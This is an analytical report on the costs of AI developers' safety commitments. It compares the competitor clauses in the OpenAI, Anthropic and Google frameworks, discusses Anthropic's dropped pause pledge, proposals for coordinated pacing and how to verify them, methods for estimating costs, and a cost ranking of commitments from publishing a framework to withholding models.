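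The models differ on whether a larger catastrophe discourages racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and a release by either carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them $1tn. If B is certain to release, A expects to lose $100bn whether or not it waits, so the disaster doesn't affect A's decision. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a larger catastrophe does discourage racing, because the rival in their model may respond to restraint by slowing down, which lowers the risk to both.

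Tan also assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. This assumption seems too strong for most commercial delays, since followers have often overtaken pioneers, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business sales. It would be more realistic if leads in AI research compounded. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, find that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage. They study developers choosing before a race begins, whereas Tan studies developers already in one.

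The value of coming first matters just as much in Gan's model. If arriving early counts for half as much, research falls from 50% to 8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, research rises to 95%, the model's maximum, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. The prize for coming first also affects how rivals respond to one lab's restraint. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps without winning. With a smaller prize, they speed up.

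Developers' ability to observe each other matters most when the risk is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds a model and when its rival sees it. Mutual restraint fails at low risk and survives at high risk, regardless of the lag. At moderate risk, it survives only if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, similarly concludes that voluntary release delays can last if the commitments are public and rivals can detect breaches.

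Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can increase danger. In their model, a developer that knows its rival's capability can work out how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information instead discourages cheating, because a developer that sees its rival speed up can respond. Their model is closer to a long-running commitment, since developers release new AI models several times a year and can react to one another.

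### Competitor clauses

Some developers write rivals' behaviour into their commitments. The table compares the latest published wording found for three of them.

| Policy | What it promises | How rivals' behaviour changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own safety plans, plus stricter commitments in specified situations | The stricter commitments apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
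| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Safeguards that reduce risk to an acceptable level | It may count a model's added risk as low if similar public models have few safeguards |

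OpenAI's clause makes a strict promise but allows exceptions, for which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The August rewrite of the framework may change the wording, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1.

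Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sets stricter duties that apply only in certain situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.

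The second commitment applies only if all relevant competitors meet the standard, so it becomes less likely to apply as their number grows. If there are five and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five meet it only 33% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. Under a third, less demanding commitment, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay anything.

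Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers rivals' conduct when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, rather than through a separate exception. For misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. For security, it can accept a lower level than it recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. The framework also warns that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Outsiders can check less under Google's framework than under OpenAI's, because Google doesn't promise to announce when a rival's behaviour has changed a decision.

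A competitor clause reduces the cost of a promise by limiting how long a developer waits alone. In the two-firm example, suppose A can release as soon as it confirms that B has released, and confirmation takes two of the six weeks. A then loses about a third of the $2bn, or $0.67bn. If B is equally likely to wait or release, A's expected cost drops from $1.05bn to $0.38bn.

The clause can also make B more likely to wait, since B would have only two weeks of selling alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain restraint similarly, with each slowing down for as long as the other does and racing after any breach. But the arrangement can fail if one developer wrongly suspects another of a breach. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts before using the clause reduces that danger, though it makes the clause slower to use.

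### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Most readers understood Anthropic's policy before February 2026 as a commitment to pause even if rivals continued. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model above a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

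The new policy, published on February 24, removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Kaplan objected to binding Anthropic while competitors pressed ahead. Qi quotes a further reason, that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

Kaplan's argument is about the benefit of a pause to the world as well as its cost to Anthropic. The policy argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. However, it still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, where the argument about careless rivals is weakest. This makes it somewhat more believable that the argument influenced the change.

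Critics reply that Anthropic had promised something firmer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. But the insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for many people's impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A commenter on the LessWrong version quotes an earlier essay that described such commitments as including delay "if needed", and finds it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". However, the same essay warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry.

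The cost of the old pledge depends heavily on which of the two readings is right. If Anthropic could drop the pledge whenever rivals failed to follow, it resembled a competitor clause and never exposed the company to the full cost of waiting alone. If the pledge was unconditional, Anthropic faced that full cost and saved much more by dropping it. But the trust the pledge earned came largely from people who read it as unconditional, including the engineer who had recommended Anthropic partly because of it.

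### The unilateral pauses of summer 2026

Within six months of the change, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without an agreement that the other would do the same. This shows that a developer will sometimes pause alone, but it doesn't refute Kaplan, because both pauses were partial, lasted weeks, and followed serious security incidents. A developer also loses less by pausing when its main rival has just had a similar incident and is likely to slow down too.

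Reputation may have reduced the cost further. Nolan describes the two companies as apparently competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where none of its competitor commitments applies, but a rival can't rely on that as it could on a promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

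### Proposals that bind every developer

In July 2026, after the security incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and Kaplan signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Kaplan's signature is consistent with the case for dropping the unilateral pledge, because a rule that also binds rivals removes most of the cost a company would bear by waiting alone.

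If a rule ensures that B also waits, A's six-week delay costs $0.1bn instead of as much as $2bn. The cost falls mainly because, when every developer is delayed by the same amount, rivals' improvements and price cuts also come later, so each model keeps most of its selling life.

A rule has to limit speed to have this effect. On September 29, six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise research's share of compute from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the gain.

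Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it makes research 20% faster, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the next model by 10 to 15 days, because the work done in that time would have taken 50 to 75 days with the new model. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 to 45 days. Developers could presumably still sell the new model during the wait if it passed the other checks. The wait would therefore cost much less than a release delay of the same length, at least until AI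 speeds up research a great deal.

Mandatory waits can also make released models less safe. In Qi's preliminary model, a developer must stop improving an AI model once it declares the model finished, then wait before releasing it. Developers respond by declaring models finished earlier, so they release worse and less safe models on the same date as they would have without the wait. This objection applies less to Amodei's plan if developers can keep improving a model's safety during the wait. They might still avoid the wait by improving their models in steps too small to count as "much stronger".

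### What coordinated pacing has to verify

A competitor would notice an early release the same day, but it might not notice secret training or a new model at work inside a rival's research team. Suppose A and B have both agreed to a six-week restriction of this kind, and A would gain $0.25bn for each week that it cheats before B finds out and responds. Breaking the agreement costs A $0.5bn in trust once B discovers the breach, while keeping it costs $0.1bn. After L weeks undetected, cheating is worth 0.25L − 0.5, so A prefers to comply only if

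0.25L − 0.5 < −0.1

B therefore has to discover cheating within 1.6 weeks, or about 11 days. A $1bn fine would extend the limit to 5.6 weeks, so heavier penalties can compensate for slower inspection, provided inspectors eventually detect the breach.

To verify a wait of 60 to 90 days, inspectors would need to know when a developer finished a much stronger model, because that is when the wait begins. They would also need records of which models the developer's researchers and AI agents were using, and evidence that no training was happening on hardware outside those records. Public release dates would not be enough, since developers use models internally for weeks or months before selling them.

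Some of the records needed to check compliance may soon exist, because Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and to use AI to search them for problems. An outside evaluator with access to such logs could check whether the company was keeping its commitments without revealing its research to rivals. But the logs would have to be complete and hard to alter, and the evaluator would need an independent way to verify them, such as comparing them with data-centre power use.

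The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both say they support some kind of outside checks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government action that would "facilitate monitoring and coordination", and Anthropic's August post similarly asks for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness matters because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to delay products. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government limits would mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms.

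US legislation would still leave out some rivals. The best closed models on public sale are three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, which is roughly the length of the longest wait Amodei suggests. If Chinese developers kept their pace and each wait set American developers back by 10 to 15 days, two or three waits would cut that lead by about a month. An estimator should therefore use a p below 1 even for a law that every American developer obeys, unless other countries adopt similar limits and let inspectors check them.

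## Sources of evidence for the estimates, and their biases

Most of the estimates so far combine a company's accounts with guesses about what would have happened without the commitment. An estimator can check them against four other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Method | What it observes | What it must assume | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building up from accounts | Revenue and spending, mostly for the whole company | How much of each depends on the commitment | Overstates lost sales and leaves out opportunity costs |
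| Natural experiment | Sales before, during and after an outside event | Nothing else changed sales, and a voluntary restriction would have the same effect | Mixes in the effects of other news |
| Event study | The share price around an announcement | Investors understood the news at once and hadn't expected it | Misses most effects and exaggerates those it finds |
| Revealed preference | What the developer gave up or refused to give up | What the developer expected and wanted | Gives a limit that people mistake for an estimate |
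| Structured expert estimates | The judgment of people who know the business | The experts know more than the public does | Ranges that are too narrow |

### Accounts and natural experiments

Company accounts give good totals but rarely break them down usefully. Even the totals can include different costs. Sevilla and colleagues found reports that OpenAI spent $300m on sales and marketing in all of 2024 but $2bn in the first half of 2025. They think the later figure includes the computing cost of serving free users. If so, an estimator who used the $2bn unadjusted and also counted free users under inference would count that computing cost twice.

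In a natural experiment, an outside event imposes the restriction, as when the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The main advantage is that the developer doesn't choose the timing. Developers that can choose tend to delay when it costs them little, so voluntary delays may understate the cost of a delay at a worse time.

The estimator still has to work out what sales would have been without the event, often by comparing the company with a similar one. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, warns that this can mislead if both companies compete in the same market. If a suspension costs Anthropic $100m of sales and $60m of that goes to OpenAI, comparing the two companies gives a gap of $160m. A software company in another market wouldn't gain Anthropic's customers, but it would be a worse guide to what Anthropic would have sold.

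### Event studies

An event study uses share prices to measure how an event changed a company's value. MacKinlay (1997) explains in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* that the method assumes investors are rational and that prices therefore reflect news immediately.

Anthropic has had a traded share price only since November 19, 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. It began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are also publicly traded, as is SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June. OpenAI still appears to be privately held. Of the listed companies, only Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI models. Changes in Alphabet's share price, for example, mostly reflect its other businesses.

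Suppose a developer worth $1tn announces a delay. The study has four steps:

1. Predict the day's return. The estimator uses several months of past prices to find how the share usually moves with the market. If it normally moves 1.5 times as much and the market rises 0.4%, the predicted return is 0.6%.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the share rises 0.5%, the abnormal return is −0.1%.
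3. Convert to dollars. A 0.1% loss on $1tn is $1bn.
4. Compare the result with ordinary noise. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, a typical day's unexplained movement is about $25bn.

By the usual 95% standard, a one-day abnormal return is significant only if it exceeds 4.9%, or $49bn, so the $1bn effect can't be distinguished from noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the estimator would need to average about 4,900 similar announcements.

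An insignificant result doesn't show that a delay cost nothing, because tests on a single company usually miss real effects (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Toward a Better Understanding of Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, 2016). Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, find that significant results tend to overstate the effect. In the example, any significant result would be at least 49 times the size of the true cost, and about 45% of those results would show a gain instead of a loss. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, offer corrections for the overstatement, but a correction can't recover an effect this small.

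Anthropic's shares are probably more volatile than those in the example. CBS News reported that they opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon, cutting the company's value by almost $300bn.

The 7% rise after Amodei announced the six-week training delay is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days by then, too few to estimate how they normally move. At a value of $1.5tn, a 7% rise is about $105bn, six times the company's third-quarter revenue. A six-week delay can't plausibly have added that much, but investors may have inferred something else from the announcement, for instance that the next model was unusually capable.

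Prediction markets are a possible substitute for share prices when a company's shares aren't traded. Before Anthropic listed, Mowshowitz used them to judge that its value fell about 4% on news of its third-quarter results. That fall, in response to a whole quarter's disappointing growth, would have failed the 4.9% test.

Researchers can reduce the noise by pooling many companies and events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are more and less sensitive to AI around the time of model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This can show how releases affect the wider market, but not what one developer lost by keeping one promise. There are far too few comparable promises to pool.

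### Choices and expert judgment

A developer's decision to keep or break a commitment puts a bound on the C it expected. If it kept the commitment, it must have expected C to be no higher than the value it places on safety for its own sake, and if it broke the commitment, it must have expected C to be higher.

Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200m when it refused the Pentagon's terms. If it expected to lose the full amount, and its margin was 60%, it valued its principles and reputation together at $120m or more. If it also foresaw the subsequent ban across all federal agencies, it valued them at much more than that. If it didn't foresee the ban, we can't tell from the refusal whether it would have accepted the larger loss.

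Choices about compute are easier to interpret because the motive is mostly commercial. When Anthropic paid $5.0bn for short-term compute in the third quarter, it presumably expected each extra chip to earn at least its rental price. If it could have rented more chips at that price but chose not to, it valued the next chip at no more than that. An estimator who knew the rental price could then use it as the shadow price of compute.

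Some inputs, such as the number of customers who would leave if Anthropic broke a particular promise, cannot be estimated from accounts or observed choices, but an estimator can ask experts for them. In a structured exercise, each expert separately gives a low, middle and high value for one input, reads the others' reasons and then revises. The organiser can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence implies.

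People usually make their ranges too narrow. Experts who rely on the same news stories can agree closely and all be wrong. The experts who spoke to *Fortune* about how much computing power OpenAI used to investigate one security incident gave a range whose top was almost four times its bottom. Customers' reactions to a broken promise are less concrete, so I expect a much wider range for them.

### What companies say about their own costs

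Developers know their own costs best, but they have reasons to misstate them. A company that wants looser rules or credit for a sacrifice gains by overstating the cost of safety. One that is selling shares or reassuring customers may understate it.

Within five weeks, Anthropic had reason both to play down the cost of its safety commitments and to emphasize it. In October 2026, when it was selling shares, Mowshowitz read its prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. On November 30, after the company had raised the money, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an essay that argued for new laws. The two documents don't contradict each other, but each suited its audience.

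A company may also understate the cost of a rule that would hurt its rivals more. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a study of environmental and workplace rules, gives a possible example. The chemical company du Pont held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, so it may have seen a ban as a chance to gain market share. An AI developer that already monitors its models heavily has a similar reason to understate the cost of mandatory monitoring.

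Even honest estimates can be too high. Harrington and colleagues explain that a company's analyst may price equipment already on sale, because it isn't worth looking for a cheaper method until the rule is final. Outside experts may not solve the problem, since the contractors who estimate costs for regulators often hire former industry employees.

Claims that make a company's finances look good also need checking. Altman and Amodei have both suggested that individual models earn back their development costs, but Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 probably didn't.

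US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the figures in one deserve more weight than a qualitative description in an essay. The risk warnings deserve less weight than the figures, because a company can protect itself by listing every risk it can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus.

### How forecasts of regulatory cost turned out

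No record exists of how accurate estimates of AI commitment costs have been, but researchers have checked similar forecasts for government regulation. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. In the 1999 version of the paper, which covered 25 rules, a forecast counted as accurate if the later figure fell within 25% of it or within the forecast's own error range.

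Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were much less one-sided. For the two main US agencies in the study, they were too high about as often as too low. Total costs came out lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, so a low final cost can mean that a rule failed. Sometimes there was less pollution to remove than regulators thought, and sometimes companies didn't fully comply.

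OpenAI's 20% compute pledge probably cost little for the same reason. An estimator who used that low cost to predict the cost of keeping similar pledges would badly underestimate it.

Many of the remaining errors arose because people found cheaper ways to comply. In the 1970s, officials expected that a limit on a chemical residue would require destroying at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and only three cows had to be destroyed.

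Later studies mostly also find that overestimates are more common, but often by a smaller margin. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviews ten surveys and finds more overestimates than underestimates in every one. The largest survey, by the US government's Office of Management and Budget, had 40 usable comparisons: 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 that were about right. The surveys reuse many of the same cases, so together they provide less evidence than ten independent surveys would. A 1997 study of 12 rules found that industry's own forecasts were too high for all 12 and more than double the later cost for 11.

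Simpson argues that frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Occasional enormous costs can pull the average above the typical outcome, so a correct forecast of the average will usually turn out too high. The average ratio of forecast to outcome can also wrongly suggest bias. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50m or $150m, a forecast of $100m is right on average, but the ratio averages 1.33.

Simpson's own test on 18 rules found no statistically significant bias, but individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much. With so few rules and such large errors, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

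More recent work concentrates on why forecasts fail. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 rules. The problems they found most often were mistaken assumptions about what would have happened without the rule and too little allowance for innovation. An earlier version of the review found that companies had complied in substantially different ways than expected for nearly 70% of the rules.

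### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

Cost estimates for testing, monitoring and classifiers are probably too high, as estimates for pollution equipment often were. These are engineering problems, and developers have strong reasons to find cheaper solutions, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Estimators also seem likely to misjudge what would have happened without a commitment, as the doubts about Anthropic's six-week delay suggest.

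The pattern is a poor guide to the cost of delays and pauses, because the regulatory forecasts mostly covered equipment and running costs and typically left out disrupted production. For an AI developer, the equivalent of disrupted production is often the largest cost. It can also grow as the company grows, while engineering costs tend to fall with experience.

Forecasts can also badly underestimate costs, as happened with the US renewable fuel standard. Morgenstern describes a study in which the price of fuel credits, an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices, exceeded the official cost estimate by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and 2014. Speculation may have raised the price, but typical prices also implied costs well above the forecast. Regulators had overlooked delays in building a new industry and the difficulty of predicting demand, and both problems also affect estimates for AI.

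Voluntary promises also bias the evidence, because a developer can drop one that becomes too expensive, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. The commitments that survive long enough to study will tend to be the cheap ones. An estimator therefore shouldn't apply a standard discount to every figure. It would be reasonable to assume that the cost of monitoring will fall, but not the cost of a pause.

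### Stating the uncertainty

An estimate should come with a range and the assumptions behind it. Suppose the lost profit from a one-month delay is the new model's monthly revenue at launch, times the share of that revenue lost to the delay, times the gross margin. Suppose also that the estimator is 90% confident in each of the ranges below, which resemble those for Fable 5.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the spread |
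| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly launch revenue | $220m | $620m | 2.8 | 45% |
| Share of a month lost | 0.39 | 0.92 | 2.4 | 30% |
| Gross margin | 30% | 65% | 2.2 | 25% |

Multiplying the three low values gives $26m, and multiplying the three high values gives $371m. That range is too wide if the inputs are independent, because all three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. For inputs that are equally likely to be wrong by a given factor either way, with a bell-shaped spread of errors on a logarithmic scale, a better rule is

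w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

where each w is the natural logarithm of the high value divided by the low value. The combined 90% range is then $45m to $212m, with a midpoint of $98m.

The last column of the table shows where more research would help most. The top of the combined range is 4.7 times the bottom. Knowing launch revenue exactly would reduce that ratio to 3.2, while knowing the margin exactly would reduce it only to 3.8. In a similar analysis of GPT-5's margins, Sevilla and colleagues were most uncertain about how much of staff pay to count as research, what OpenAI spent on marketing in late 2025 and how much revenue it earned while GPT-5 was its main model.

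Inputs often move together; for example, a model with no close rival can have both high sales and a high margin. If launch revenue and margin rise and fall together perfectly, the range widens to $36m–$266m. An estimator who assumes that positively correlated inputs are independent will usually be overconfident.

The average cost in the independent case is about $109m, which is higher than the midpoint because the range extends further above it than below. C is an expected value, so the estimator should use $109m. But the actual cost will be lower about 59% of the time, which illustrates Simpson's point that a forecast can seem biased when it isn't.

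Sometimes the estimator should report each possible cost and its probability instead of a single range. In the example of two developers with similar models, A's delay costs either $0.1bn or $2bn, depending on what B does, and A will never face the average of the two.

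## Ranking commitments from cheapest to costliest

An estimate whose high figure is ten times its low one can still show whether a commitment costs millions of dollars or billions. That is enough to sort many of the commitments AI developers make, but not to tell which of two with similar costs is more expensive.

### A procedure in six steps

1. State the commitment precisely. Anthropic undertakes to publish a system card with each new model family, which is less work than a card for every model.
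2. Name the breach it rules out. Publishing no card saves all the work, while publishing one three weeks late saves only the rush.
3. List the cost components without overlap, such as staff, outside fees, compute and lost sales.
4. Fix the assumption about rivals, since a delay costs far less if they wait too.
5. Estimate a low and a high figure.
6. Divide both by the developer's quarterly revenue.

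The last step, dividing by revenue, allows comparisons between firms and years. A commitment that costs $100m takes 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but would have taken 7% of the $1.4bn that Nolan gives for the same quarter of 2025. Revenue is a crude measure, because losing 1% of it matters more to a developer with thin profit margins. For a developer with no sales yet, cash in hand would be a better divisor.

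### What disclosure costs

The few available estimates suggest that a safety framework takes about one person-year of work. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) gave several language models the draft of a New York law on frontier AI and had them estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The first year would therefore cost between about $0.1m (1,070 hours at $100 an hour, roughly a lawyer's wage in California's official estimates) and $1.4m (2,810 hours at $500 an hour, or $1m a year for a full-time employee).

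The draft law also required audits and five years of records, so a framework alone should take less time. But language models' estimates are weak evidence. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three models a similar question about a proposed federal reporting rule, and the answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

Official figures aren't much firmer. The US government expected the same rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At the $56 an hour that California's economists used for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, 333 hours cost about $19,000, so the executive's estimate is at least 30 times the government's. The gap hardly matters for a ranking, because even $815,500 is only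 0.005% of $15bn.

People with opposite aims also arrive at similar sums, which makes the estimates more credible. Rinehart thinks the New York bill risked becoming a bureaucratic burden. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter European rules, put technical documentation and a quality management system at €360,000 per model. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistics office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance would cost about $600,000, and $100,000 a year after that.

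No one seems to have published the cost of a system card. The nearest equivalent is the extra team that The Future Society assumed for internal evaluations: three operations or legal staff and two researchers, working for three months. The team would cost €362,500 (about $0.4m) at San Francisco salaries, or $1.25m at $1m a year each.

A card could cost much more if it revealed a method. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that insights about algorithms are often compact and easy to transfer, and that leaks could erase advantages worth years of work and billions of dollars. Developers can avoid most of this cost by describing what a model does and leaving out how they built it.

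### What outside testing costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the best current price estimates, though it calls them loose and very uncertain. A limited audit costs around $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors use several versions of the model, with its safety classifiers on or off, but take most of what the company tells them on trust. For $1 million or more, they spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal documents and interviewing staff. Giving auditors continuous access costs several million dollars a year.

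The Future Society estimated a lower cost in 2023. It assumed ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, a €30,000 flat fee, and a month's work by 1.5 of the developer's employees, which comes to about €92,000. It also assumed that one evaluation in ten would fail and need repeating, which raises the expected cost to €101,000. For the largest models, it assumed three months of testing and a 90% chance of a repeat, for a total of €410,000.

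Industry's own figure is similar. NTIA's *Required evaluations* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce told a federal agency that audits cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". It also cites a working group that called the cost modest compared with the cost of development.

Difficult tests cost more because they require expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a developer asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

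Two weeks of access is shorter than most of the audits priced above, so a developer that promises only two weeks is paying for a fairly shallow check. It may also pay less than these prices, because some of the organizations that test Anthropic's models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for someone other than the developer to fund its deeper audits, which would remove the fee from C.

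### What securing model weights costs

I know of no published price for protecting model weights, and the cost depends on which thieves the developer wants to stop. On RAND's five-level scale, Security Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and Level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier developers have finished Level 2 and are working towards Level 3, with a few starting on Level 4. Only work beyond what a developer would do anyway counts towards C.

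Level 5 would change how a developer works. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1bn. The draft standard calls for a network with no outside connections, shielded buildings, and staff vetting close to a government clearance. Machines that hold the weights have to be in one facility, and large transfers between facilities have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. For a developer that trains this way, the lost research could cost more than the shielded buildings.

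The ranking below uses a weaker promise, to stop criminal groups and insiders, and both its low and high cost figures are guesses. The low figure is $50m a year, for 50 extra specialists at $1m each. The high figure is $580m a year, made up of $200m for 200 specialists and $380m for adding 5% to the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI puts at $38bn, spread over five years.

The net cost should be lower, because better security helps protect what the whole training investment produced. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft can endanger a developer's business. If a theft would cost the developer $10bn, and better security cut the yearly chance of one from 3% to 1%, the security would save $200m a year on average. A programme costing $300m a year would then have a net cost of $100m a year.

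Developers still have reason to buy too little security, since stolen weights also endanger people who aren't their customers. Another RAND study found that overseers of the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries created security rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

### The ranking for one developer

The developer in the table earns $15bn a quarter and spends $9bn a quarter on compute, the same proportion as Anthropic. It releases four models a year, two of them flagships. A flagship adds $200m to $570m to monthly revenue at launch, the same share of sales as Fable 5. Rivals do not respond to what the developer does.

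The table lists the cost of recurring commitments over one year, and the cost of delays and pauses when they fall due. These are gross costs, which leave out trust and penalties. A "derived" figure is calculated from published numbers, while an "assumed" one depends mainly on a guess. No figure is "sourced", meaning taken from a published price for the whole commitment.

| Commitment | Low | High | Share of a quarter's revenue |
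| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | $0.1m (derived) | $1.4m (assumed) | 0.001%–0.01% |
| Give outside testers two weeks with each model | $1.2m (derived) | $6m (assumed) | 0.01%–0.04% |
| Publish a system card with each model | $1.6m (derived) | $5m (assumed) | 0.01%–0.03% |
| Secure weights against criminals and insiders | $50m (assumed) | $580m (assumed) | 0.3%–4% |
| Delay a flagship by one month | $41m (derived) | $0.9bn (assumed) | 0.3%–6% |
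| Pause the largest training run for a month | $62m (assumed) | $1.6bn (assumed) | 0.4%–10% |
| Delay a flagship by three months | $0.13bn (derived) | $2.5bn (assumed) | 0.9%–17% |
| Monitor risky workloads | $0.2bn (assumed) | $2.2bn (assumed) | 1%–14% |
| Bar a class of customers | $0.4bn (assumed) | $2.5bn (derived) | 2%–17% |
| Withhold one flagship for good | $0.3bn (derived) | $5bn (assumed) | 2%–34% |
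| Reserve an extra 5% of compute for safety | $1.8bn (derived) | $4.5bn (derived) | 12%–30% |
| Withhold every model above a capability threshold | $9bn (assumed) | $36bn (assumed) | 60%–240% |

For outside testing, the low figure is four limited audits at $300,000 each. The high figure is four deeper ones, each with five unpublished software flaws:

4 × ($1m + 5 × $0.1m) = $6m

Dividing by $15bn gives 0.008% and 0.04%.

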